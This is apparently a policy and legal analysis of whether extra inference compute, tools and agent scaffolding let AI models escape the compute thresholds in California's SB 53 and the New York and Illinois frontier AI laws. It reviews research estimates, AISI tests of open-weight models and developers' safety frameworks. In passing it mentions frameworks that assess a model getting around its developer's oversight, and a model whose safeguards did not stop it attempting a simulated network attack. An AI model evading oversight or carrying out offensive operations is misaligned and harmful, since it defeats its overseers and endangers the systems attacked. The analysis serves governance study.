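All the estimates apply only within limits. Epoch AI puts the useful span at "often a few orders of magnitude" in *Train once, deploy many*. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every period studied, though that number was generally higher for newer models.

### A worked example

A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is over the European threshold but a factor of 5 below the 10^26 in the American state laws. If inference compute rises by a factor of r, the rule of thumb gives an equivalent training compute of 2 × 10^25 × r^0.7. A tenfold rise multiplies the equivalent training compute by about 5, which brings the model almost exactly to 10^26.

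| Rise in inference compute | Equivalent training compute at 0.7 | At the low estimate of 0.5 | Cost of a task that used to cost 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | $0.50 |
| 100-fold | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | $5 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.5 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^26 | $50 |

Pistillo and Villalobos's general estimate is about 2 × 10^27 for the range from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. On the low estimate, the model needs a 25-fold increase to reach the threshold. Their larger figures for mathematics and coding would raise the model to between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29, but the 5-cent task would then cost $5,000 to $50,000.

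Using more inference compute to make up for less training saves money only if the model performs few enough tasks. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. At those prices, training a model with 2 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 saves $56 million. The larger model would use roughly twice as much compute per token, so a task might cost 11 cents on it, against 50 cents on the smaller model with ten times the inference compute. The extra inference cost would cancel the saving after about 140 million tasks, which a popular service could reach quickly. For someone with a thousand important tasks, it would be only about $390.

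Pistillo and Villalobos likewise suggest that the loophole may worry regulators less than expected, because using it makes every interaction more expensive. That expense would deter a company that wants to sell a mass-market product without being regulated, but it would hardly deter a small group with one target.

The cost disadvantage is also shrinking. For a given amount of training compute, developers now favour smaller models trained on more data, which are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla found that models were getting about 42% smaller a year relative to the traditional optimum. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), older scaling laws assumed that a model answers each question once, and the best balance of model size and training data changes when users will sample many answers.

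The equivalents in the table are also easy to misread because they compare a model that has extra inference compute with a larger model that does not, and in 2026 the larger models also reason at length. A model that already writes thousands of tokens before it answers has part of the gain that extra inference compute can provide.

### The argument that thresholds no longer work

The objection predates reasoning models. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

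Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer that draws on Hooker's essay, lists step-by-step reasoning, tools and better data among the ways to improve a model without a matching rise in training compute. Its main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. For example, Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. But Llama 3 was newer, so the comparison is stronger evidence of progress in data and algorithms than of gains from inference. Heim and Koessler replied that such progress is gradual and is not a way of evading the rules. They also argued that the essay paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which in their view is only to pick out models for a closer look.

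A compute threshold is supposed to separate the few systems that could be dangerous from the many that could not. Ord argues that a model below the threshold may perform like one above it if users apply more inference compute to each task, even without better algorithms or new training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute and reaches the level of a 10^27 model. At first this might happen only on a few important tasks, where someone could afford to multiply inference compute by 100,000.

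In the first version, from early 2025, Ord wrote that this "threatens to break this entire approach". Ord also saw a problem with repairing it. A training threshold applies to the model itself, but one that counted inference compute would depend on how each customer uses the model, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

In the milder October 2025 version, Ord writes only that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds. He reasons that models with large training runs can also use extra inference compute, that the most capable systems will probably still be among them, and that existing methods often plateau. But the concern remains. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model, and Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research agent, built on o3, might well outperform a system trained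 with 10^26 operations while technically falling below that threshold.

Raising a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^27 would take about 16,000 times the inference compute at Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate between training and inference, close to Ord's figure of 10,000. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that this would work, because scores level off first. Ansari claims a smaller jump, from 10^24 to the level of 10^26, but offers no measurements. At the same exchange rate, that jump would take about 600 times the inference compute, which is more believable, at least for tasks where answers can be checked reliably.

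Ruiloba Portilla takes another of Ord's arguments more seriously. A developer can use heavy inference to produce good answers, then train a model on them to give similar answers without the extra inference. This is called distillation, and the developer can repeat it with each improved model. The training changes the weights and adds operations, but possibly far fewer than a larger model would need. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model reduce the operations needed by up to tenfold. Generating the answers is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, which is very uncertain, is that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year.

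### Do larger models gain more?

Heim and Koessler accept that enhancements can make a model much more capable in absolute terms, but they deny that enhancements will let it skip several generations and match models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Some enhancements work better on larger models, so applying the same ones to every model should leave their ranking by capability largely unchanged.

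The data from 2026 mostly support them. In Ruiloba Portilla's results, models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The cleanest comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model also gained about five times as much from additional tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the problems were easy enough for it. This is only one pair of models, each run at a few settings, but it agrees with AISI's finding that newer models make better use of long runs.

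However, a model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes how GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI found that it could get more from the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. The example is also consistent with Heim and Koessler's claim, which ruled out only jumps across orders of magnitude.

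*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually bring models trained with little compute close to the best ones. If each tenfold increase in training compute improves performance less than the last, even a very large lead in compute will eventually give little advantage. Models trained with more compute would still rank higher, but regulators could no longer infer much from that ranking about which models are dangerous.

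Heim and Koessler partly allowed for this. They advised regulators to base the threshold on what enhanced systems can do, and suggested a safety margin of about one order of magnitude for future enhancements. A regulator who thought that danger began at 10^26 would then set the threshold at 10^25, which would cover the model in the worked example. At the 0.7 rate, this margin covers a rise in inference compute of about 27-fold, but a determined user could pay for much more than that on a single task.

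### Open-weight models in 2026

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More people can reach any given level of performance (the access effect), and those who spend most reach new levels (the performance effect). Extra inference compute is not the same as cheaper training, but the distinction applies to it too. A lagging model might overtake the frontier and be the first to show dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for, or it might stay behind but still reach a fixed level at which it can do serious harm.

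Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best available test. Their developers usually have less compute than the leading American companies and cannot limit how much inference compute a user adds.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, may be close to the worked example. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, it uses 104 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so reaching 10^26 operations would require about 160 trillion tokens. Training on 32 trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^25 operations. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which could add a good deal.

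AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3's cyber abilities, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places them significantly below those of the most recent leading models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had earlier put another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier.

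The gap is wider on longer tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's results on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. GLM-5.2, also open-weight, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than even the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI noted that the gap was larger than on its narrow cyber tasks. If more tokens could easily make up for a weaker model, one would expect the weaker models to catch up on long tasks like these.

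K3 looks stronger on Moonshot's own benchmarks, where it generally beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Extra inference compute probably explains part of this. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi notes that Moonshot ran all the tests at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than its rivals used, and estimates that the model is at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. The extra tokens also leave K3 with little of its price advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* puts the average cost per task at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

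Moonshot seems to have concluded that inference was not enough. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, summarises the company's view that open-weight developers had moved quickly on inference and reinforcement learning but had barely increased the size of their models. Moonshot increased model size with K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters in total.

None of this isolates the effect of training compute, because the companies also differ in data, algorithms and staff. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If that is true, some of K3's ability would come from Anthropic's training runs.

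The results are much less reassuring about the danger posed by models at a fixed level of capability. K3 completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A better model elsewhere does not protect a company from such an attack unless someone has already used it to find and fix the weakness. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the leaders' head start for this kind of defence, but warn that attackers may keep the advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology.

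That head start is short. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI describes the risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible", since nobody can recall public weights.

Heim and Koessler's reply is therefore much stronger against the objection that a model below the threshold could overtake those above it than against the objection that it could reach a fixed level of danger. Even on overtaking, they assume that everyone uses about the same amount of compute for inference. An attacker can put a thousand times the usual compute into one target, while the defender runs a stronger model at its ordinary setting across a whole network. The attacker's model could then outperform the defender's despite having less training behind it, even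 though the defender's model would still be better at equal inference compute.

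## Do the US definitions of a frontier model count anything besides training?

The US definitions almost certainly do not cover a model whose training compute is below the threshold, however much compute it uses at inference. California's SB 53 counts operations used for training, including any training the developer does after the first run, and the New York and Illinois acts copy that language nearly word for word. The rest of the text and the arithmetic both weigh against the argument for a wider reading, which relies on the word "system" and the phrase "other material modifications".

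### The California text

SB 53 defines a frontier model using a series of nested terms. The broadest, in the text that AGORA reproduces, is "artificial intelligence model", which means a machine-based or otherwise engineered "system that varies in its level of autonomy" and works out from its input how to produce outputs affecting physical or virtual surroundings. This definition is so broad that it probably covers an email spam filter.

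A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. None of these properties depends on how capable the model is.

A frontier model is a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. Under the definition's second paragraph, that quantity includes computing for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

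Without that paragraph, a developer could end the first training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, call the rest of the training fine-tuning, and argue that the model never crossed the threshold. The dispute is about whether the paragraph does more than prevent this.

### The argument for counting additions

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then gives it a browser, a memory and 100 times the usual inference compute. A lawyer could argue that the result is a frontier model because California defines a model as a kind of "system". Engineers often use "model" for the weights and "system" for the weights together with everything around them. The definition also mentions autonomy, which depends heavily on scaffolding and permissions. The engineer's overnight agent, for example, became far more autonomous with no change to its weights. On this argument, the act regulates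 the whole working agent.

The lawyer would then turn to "other material modifications". In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget increased the length of tasks that models could complete from about 2 hours to about 14. It would be odd to call that change immaterial. Technical writers also sometimes use "modify" for additions outside the weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes separable modules as modifying the system, even though they leave the base model unchanged.

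Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the Illinois act, describes the count as including the original training run and "any material modifications to a preceding foundation model". This condensed version leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the word "other", so someone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that a new tool might count. The firm doesn't argue that tools count.

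### Why the narrow reading is stronger

On the narrow reading, the count includes only computing used to make or change the trained model. The main reason to prefer this reading is that the second paragraph describes the quantity of computing power with which a developer "trained" the model, and connecting a browser to a model does not train it. The definition of a frontier developer also supports this reading, because it depends on how much computing power a person has used, or intends to use, "to train the frontier model".

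Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "other material modifications", as limited to things of the same kind as those listed, a rule known as *ejusdem generis*. The methods listed here, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both adjust weights through further training. Even if the general phrase covered only similar changes, it would still add to the list, because there are other ways to alter a trained model. The taxonomy lists knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model, machine unlearning, which removes some of what it learned, and model merging, which combines several models. A developer who used one of these could not leave out the computing just because the method was neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning.

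Elsewhere the act treats the software around a model as separate from it. Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If combining a model with software already counted as modification, the last item would add little. Statutes often contain overlapping words, so this is weaker evidence than the verb. But the definition of catastrophic risk also distinguishes the model from other software, in an exception for some harms that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software".

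The word "system" is not enough to support the lawyer's argument. It appears in the definition that separates AI from everything else, which covers systems with little autonomy as well as those with a lot. The phrase about autonomy describes how AI systems differ, but whether one is a frontier model depends on the number of computing operations, not on a set level of autonomy.

Even if a court accepted that a browser is a material modification, the developer could add only the computing "for" that modification. Writing the connecting software and switching it on takes a negligible number of operations next to 10^26. To get the model over the threshold, the lawyer would also have to count the operations used when customers run the agent, so a model could become a frontier model because customers used it heavily. By Pistillo and Villalobos's rule for efficiently trained models, a model trained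 with 8 × 10^25 operations needs about 9 × 10^11 to produce a token. Customers would use up the remaining 2 × 10^25 after about 22 trillion tokens, which a service producing 100 billion tokens a day would reach in about seven months. The act attaches frontier developer status when training begins, but nobody could have known then when the model would cross the threshold.

The legislature's stated purposes don't justify the broad reading. In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls for legislation that tracks "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", which might favour that reading, but in the same sentence it seeks to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledges that those companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislators therefore foresaw that dangerous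 models could fall outside the definition, and left them to a later law.

No court has ruled on the phrase. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the other two acts take effect in January 2027. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* covers an appeal over a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose their training data. A court could still reject the narrow reading, but a developer would have good grounds for relying on it. "Modified" may have a broader meaning in "substantially modified", the phrase that determines when a covered model needs a new report, because that phrase isn't tied to a number of computing operations.

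### Working the count

The table applies the narrow reading to a model whose first training run took 8 × 10^25 operations. One company does all the work.

| What the developer adds | Operations that count | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute | 8.08 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning with 3 × 10^25 operations | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
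| A browser, a memory and 100 times the inference compute | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| A browser, and 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in how to use it | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model becomes a frontier model once further training adds more than a quarter to its original compute. That would have been very unusual in 2024, when Heim and Koessler knew of no general-purpose model whose fine-tuning had used that large a share. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning could now pass a quarter, so the sentence on counting compute matters more than it would have two years ago.

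The uncovered agent, with its browser and memory, may well be more capable than the covered model. By the 0.7 rule of thumb, running the agent at 100 times the usual inference compute is equivalent to training with about 2 × 10^27 operations, twenty times the threshold. On tasks where the rule holds at that scale, the agent would do better than the covered model run at its ordinary setting.

Training and inference also overlap more than the table suggests. When a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning, it is running inference. The act includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both the attempts and the adjustments to the weights. On that reading, the computing a model uses on a programming task counts if the task is part of its training, but not if the same model does the same task for a customer.

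Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers that another model produced, is harder to classify. The fine-tuning counts, but the act doesn't specify whether the computing used to produce the answers is "for" that fine-tuning. A developer just below the threshold might have to decide whether to include it. The taxonomy treats a model trained to copy another's outputs as new and independent, and if the law did the same, the copied model's original training run might not count either.

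Most models that a company could put inside an agent are currently below the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful are above it, and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Larger training runs will therefore bring many more models under these laws, however the dispute about modifications is resolved.

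### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a frontier model as one that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model that only just passed the compute threshold would not have met the cost test. The 2026 amendment dropped the cost test and adopted California's wording.

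The table compares the California text with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text.

| Provision | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence model" | Same as California | No definition of its own |
| "Foundation model" | Same | Same |
| "Frontier model" and the counting sentence | Same, apart from a cross-reference | Same, apart from a cross-reference |
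| "Frontier developer" | Same, apart from a cross-reference | Reworded |
| "Deploy" | Same | Also exempts access given mainly for research |
| Finding on models behind the frontier | Omitted | No findings |

The phrase "other material modifications" and the list before it are therefore identical in all three acts. A California ruling on the phrase would not bind courts in the other states, but they would probably consider it.

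Illinois departs most from California in its broadest terms. It doesn't define "artificial intelligence model", and it takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from an act about digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 550/5* defines AI as "a machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition doesn't mention levels of autonomy, so the argument from autonomy, already weak in California, has no textual basis in Illinois. The argument from "system" is weaker too, because the word is part of the definition of AI in general and Illinois leaves "model" to its ordinary meaning.

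The Illinois definition of a frontier developer covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power. It omits California's reference to computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use". The omission could matter for a developer partway through a training run, but it doesn't allow tools to be counted, because the computing power must still be part of training.

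The broad reading is slightly more likely to succeed in New York. The definitions there match California's, but New York's law lacks the finding that leaves models behind the frontier to future legislation, so a court would have one less reason to reject the broad reading. The stronger reasons, the verb and the list in the definitions, would remain.

### The wording that SB 1047 had

Before SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a more demanding California bill with a definition that named tools and surrounding software.

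SB 1047 also had a capability test for a time. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* recounts that the bill at first covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and models expected to have capabilities similar to what that much compute would have produced in 2024. By June 2024, amendments had replaced this with a single test of more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The capability test might have covered a model trained with less compute, but it depended on what developers expected of the model and did not mention scaffolding.

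The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, includes the bill's text with proposed amendments. The amended text mentions tools in a separate definition, that of "post-training modification", which means changing the capabilities of a covered model by any means. The examples are fine-tuning, removing safeguards, "providing the model with access to tools or data", and combining the model with other software or integrating it into that software. The list was almost the same before the amendments.

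The bill then used this idea to define a "covered model derivative", which could be any of four things:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

A covered model given a browser and run in a loop would have been a derivative on two of these grounds. The committee said it wanted developers to be responsible for derivatives as well as original models because the existing text exempted derivatives from most duties. A developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy.

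Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more would have created a new covered model, and whoever did it would have become responsible for it. The committee doubted that this threshold was low enough. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. That is 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens in 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, the point at which OpenAI said a model's behaviour starts to change. The committee's amendments therefore allowed a state agency to revise both the training and the fine-tuning thresholds from 2027. Tools had no threshold, so any addition that changed a covered model's capabilities counted.

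AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the final bill, keeps the wording on the four kinds of derivative and extends "post-training modification" to changes made to derivatives. Developers would have had to guard against unsafe modifications, describe how their testing assessed the risks of modifications, and take reasonable care that derivatives did not create unreasonable risks of critical harm. The final text also added a condition that fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million to create a derivative. Read literally, a copy with a new browser was a derivative, but a copy fine-tuned for $5 million was not.

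SB 1047 would still not have covered the agent built on the 8 × 10^25 model. Every derivative had to start as a covered model, so the wording about tools applied only above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the same limit applied to fine-tuning, which apparently would not have counted towards the threshold if the starting model was below it. On that reading, if reinforcement learning counted as fine-tuning, SB 1047 would not have covered a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, whereas SB 53 does. SB 53 counts more kinds of training towards the threshold, though it dropped the language about tools.

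Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, quotes part of his veto message. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The quoted part doesn't mention post-training modification.

By that hearing, SB 53 no longer defined "post-training modification" or "covered model derivative", but it covered smaller models in another way. Its duties fell on "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and applied to those developers' foundation models generally. A company with one model above the threshold would also have had to report critical safety incidents involving a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, whether or not that model had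 access to a browser.

The bill lost that coverage before it passed. A second committee analysis, also titled *SB 53* (September 2025), describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including the exclusion of foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold. The list doesn't mention post-training modification, which was gone from the bill by July, and neither Wiener nor the committee appears to have publicly explained the removal.

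SB 53, the enacted law, reuses some of SB 1047's language. Its exception for certain harms involving "other software" closely resembles one in the final SB 1047, and its definition of "artificial intelligence model" matches the June 2024 version of that bill word for word, including "system" and "level of autonomy". The June 2024 version also had separate provisions for models with tools and models combined with other software, which would have been largely unnecessary if "system" already included the tools and the software. A court would give limited weight to a bill that never became law, but this history makes it harder to argue that the word "system" alone extends SB 53 to such additions.

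## When do new tools or agent software on a covered model trigger new duties?

The state laws cover a model once its training has passed 10^26 operations, whether or not it can use a browser. They are less clear about what the developer must do when it adds a browser to a covered model.

Suppose a developer with revenues above $500 million releases a covered model as a chatbot in March, with the transparency report that California requires. In July its engineers give the model control of a web browser, a memory that lasts between sessions, and software that runs multiple copies of the model on one job. The company's staff use the new agents through the summer, and in October the company starts selling them, with the model's weights unchanged since March.

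### Three duties in California

In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, three duties could apply to these agents:

| Duty | What sets it off | Timing | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Revised framework, with a justification | A "material modification" of the framework | Within 30 days | The public |
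| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | The calendar | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The internal-use summary is the first duty to apply, because it doesn't depend on a sale. The company doesn't offer the agents to outsiders over the summer, so it deploys nothing and owes no transparency report, however capable the agents are. But a large developer must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Its framework must also describe how it assesses that risk, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments before using a model extensively in-house. Agents that browse the web and work in teams are an obvious subject for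 such an assessment.

The word "any" weakens this duty, which requires the company to summarise the assessments it has made but not to make a new one because the tools have changed. If its framework doesn't call for a new assessment in July, the next summary could rest on tests of the March chatbot. The state might also not learn about the agents until almost three months after they started running. The public would not learn about them, because the act exempts these summaries from California's public records law.

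A framework can narrow the duty further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents the company's compliance with SB 53 and the European rules, applies its risk assessment process to released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks of circumventing oversight, and does not list those cases.

The duty to publish a revised framework depends on a change to the framework, so adding tools to a model does not trigger it alone. The company might still have to revise the framework if, for instance, the framework's tests assume one model answering one person and it has no procedure for teams of agents. The act requires a review of the framework at least once a year, with updates "as appropriate". DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define a "material modification" of a framework either.

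The company's duties for the October sale depend on whether the agents are a substantially modified version of the March model. If they are, the company must publish a report on their intended uses and any general restrictions on them. As a large developer, it must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. If the agents are not a substantially modified version, the company can rely on its March report on the chatbot.

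### Does adding tools modify a model?

Section 22757.12(a)(6) of SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The statute does not define "substantially modified", and the phrase is not among the definitions that California's Department of Technology will review every year.

The phrase is ambiguous on its own. In the sentence on counting compute, "material modifications" almost certainly means changes to the trained model, and courts generally presume that a word keeps one meaning throughout a statute. On this reading, the October agents are the March model combined with new software, so the company owes no report.

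The report's purpose gives some support for a wider reading. Browser control changes a model's intended uses, which the report must state, and may change the catastrophic risks, which the report must summarise. The phrase "enough to require disclosures" also sounds like a test of degree, in which a change matters if it makes the old report misleading. The wording still favours the narrow reading, but less strongly than it does in the compute count.

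It is also unclear whether a developer's own test for "substantially modified" is final, though there is good reason to think it is not. Every frontier developer must publish at least a basic transparency report on a substantially modified model, but only large ones need a framework. A company with revenues of $300 million that trained a frontier model would have this duty without a framework that defines the phrase. "Substantially modified" must therefore have some meaning of its own, and California's Attorney General could argue that a large developer's test falls short of it.

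No court has defined the phrase. A regulator might do so sooner in New York, where the RAISE Act uses the same phrase and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, authorizes rulemaking. For now, a large developer in California applies a test it wrote itself.

### The developers' tests

California gave developers little instruction on what to write in their plans. In its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans and only requires developers to explain their approach.

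OpenAI's framework has no stated test for when a model is substantially modified, but it does have a rule for updating reports on models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update such a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the model's risks. Examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, or a case where the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk".

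This last example fits the October agents well. If OpenAI were the company in the example, it would have to ask whether the browser, the memory and the teams had materially raised the risk, even if the model's weights had not changed.

The nearest equivalent for California is a passage on "light-touch" evaluations, which is not limited to European law. OpenAI "may from time to time" run these evaluations to find out whether a report needs updating, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. New tools could be such a reason. But "may" commits OpenAI to very little, and it seems doubtful that the passage satisfies section 22757.12(a)(6), which calls for a description of how the developer decides.

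For California, OpenAI has not committed to reassessing a model's risk when it adds tools. This omission is odd because the same document considers tools and autonomy when judging how dangerous a model is. Its highest tier of cyber risk includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Its highest tier for loss of control describes a model that can operate autonomously for extended periods. OpenAI also treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound, partly because scaffolding keeps improving.

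Google uses measured capability to decide when to reassess a model. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, it assesses a new model's risks before the first external deployment and reassesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a version meets that test, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI. The post adds that Google does not appear to have written a separate framework for legal compliance, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

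The advantage of a capability test here is that an improvement counts whether it comes from new weights or new software. If browser control and memory raised the March model's success rate on network attacks from 10% to 40%, few people would deny that this was a material increase in performance. But Google applies the test to subsequent versions of a model, and could argue that the same weights in a new product are not a new version. Nobody will detect the gain, either, unless somebody runs the model with the new tools. And a material increase triggers a risk assessment rather than a public report.

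Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Its announcement of the compliance framework describes tiers for evaluating capabilities but doesn't explain when a change to a model is substantial. SB 53 leaves that definition to the framework. In the same announcement, Anthropic proposes a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", a phrase that SB 53 also uses without defining.

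PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, described Anthropic's July 2025 federal proposal as requiring updates when models receive "substantial capability additions". If this is what Anthropic means by modification, adding browser control could qualify, since a model can gain a capability without new weights. But PPC Land's paraphrase is weak evidence of how Anthropic would apply the framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Meta and xAI among nine developers whose safety policies include capability thresholds, and notes that xAI relies unusually heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Thresholds like these set out what a developer should do once a test has revealed a dangerous ability. The developer decides separately when to repeat the test, and that is the decision that matters for the October agents.

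Compliance can depend on the wording of a company's own policy, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, the company's older safety policy. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

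GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model, so whether it needed a report did not depend on the meaning of "substantially modified". Critics would find it harder to challenge an agent product built on an existing model, because if the developer decides that the product needs no report, it publishes nothing that they could compare with its framework.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would define the term. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. It is not law; LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees.

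The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing model weights and adding a new feature.

This wording applies to the October agents much more easily than California's does. Browser control and lasting memory are new features in any ordinary sense, and the ability to run teams of agents probably is too. None of the bill's examples requires the developer to change the weights, so the company could not defend itself by showing that the weights have not changed since March. If the change required a risk assessment, the company would have to publish a report describing the modification, along with the assessment and its results.

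The definition fits new weights less well. A company that retrains its model and offers it through the same chat window has arguably not changed how it deploys the model. The retrained model might count as a new one, which would need a report anyway. The bill's sentence on counting compute also implies that retraining is a modification, because it refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". But then a term defined by deployment helps determine how much compute went into training, and the few operations needed to connect a browser might count towards the threshold.

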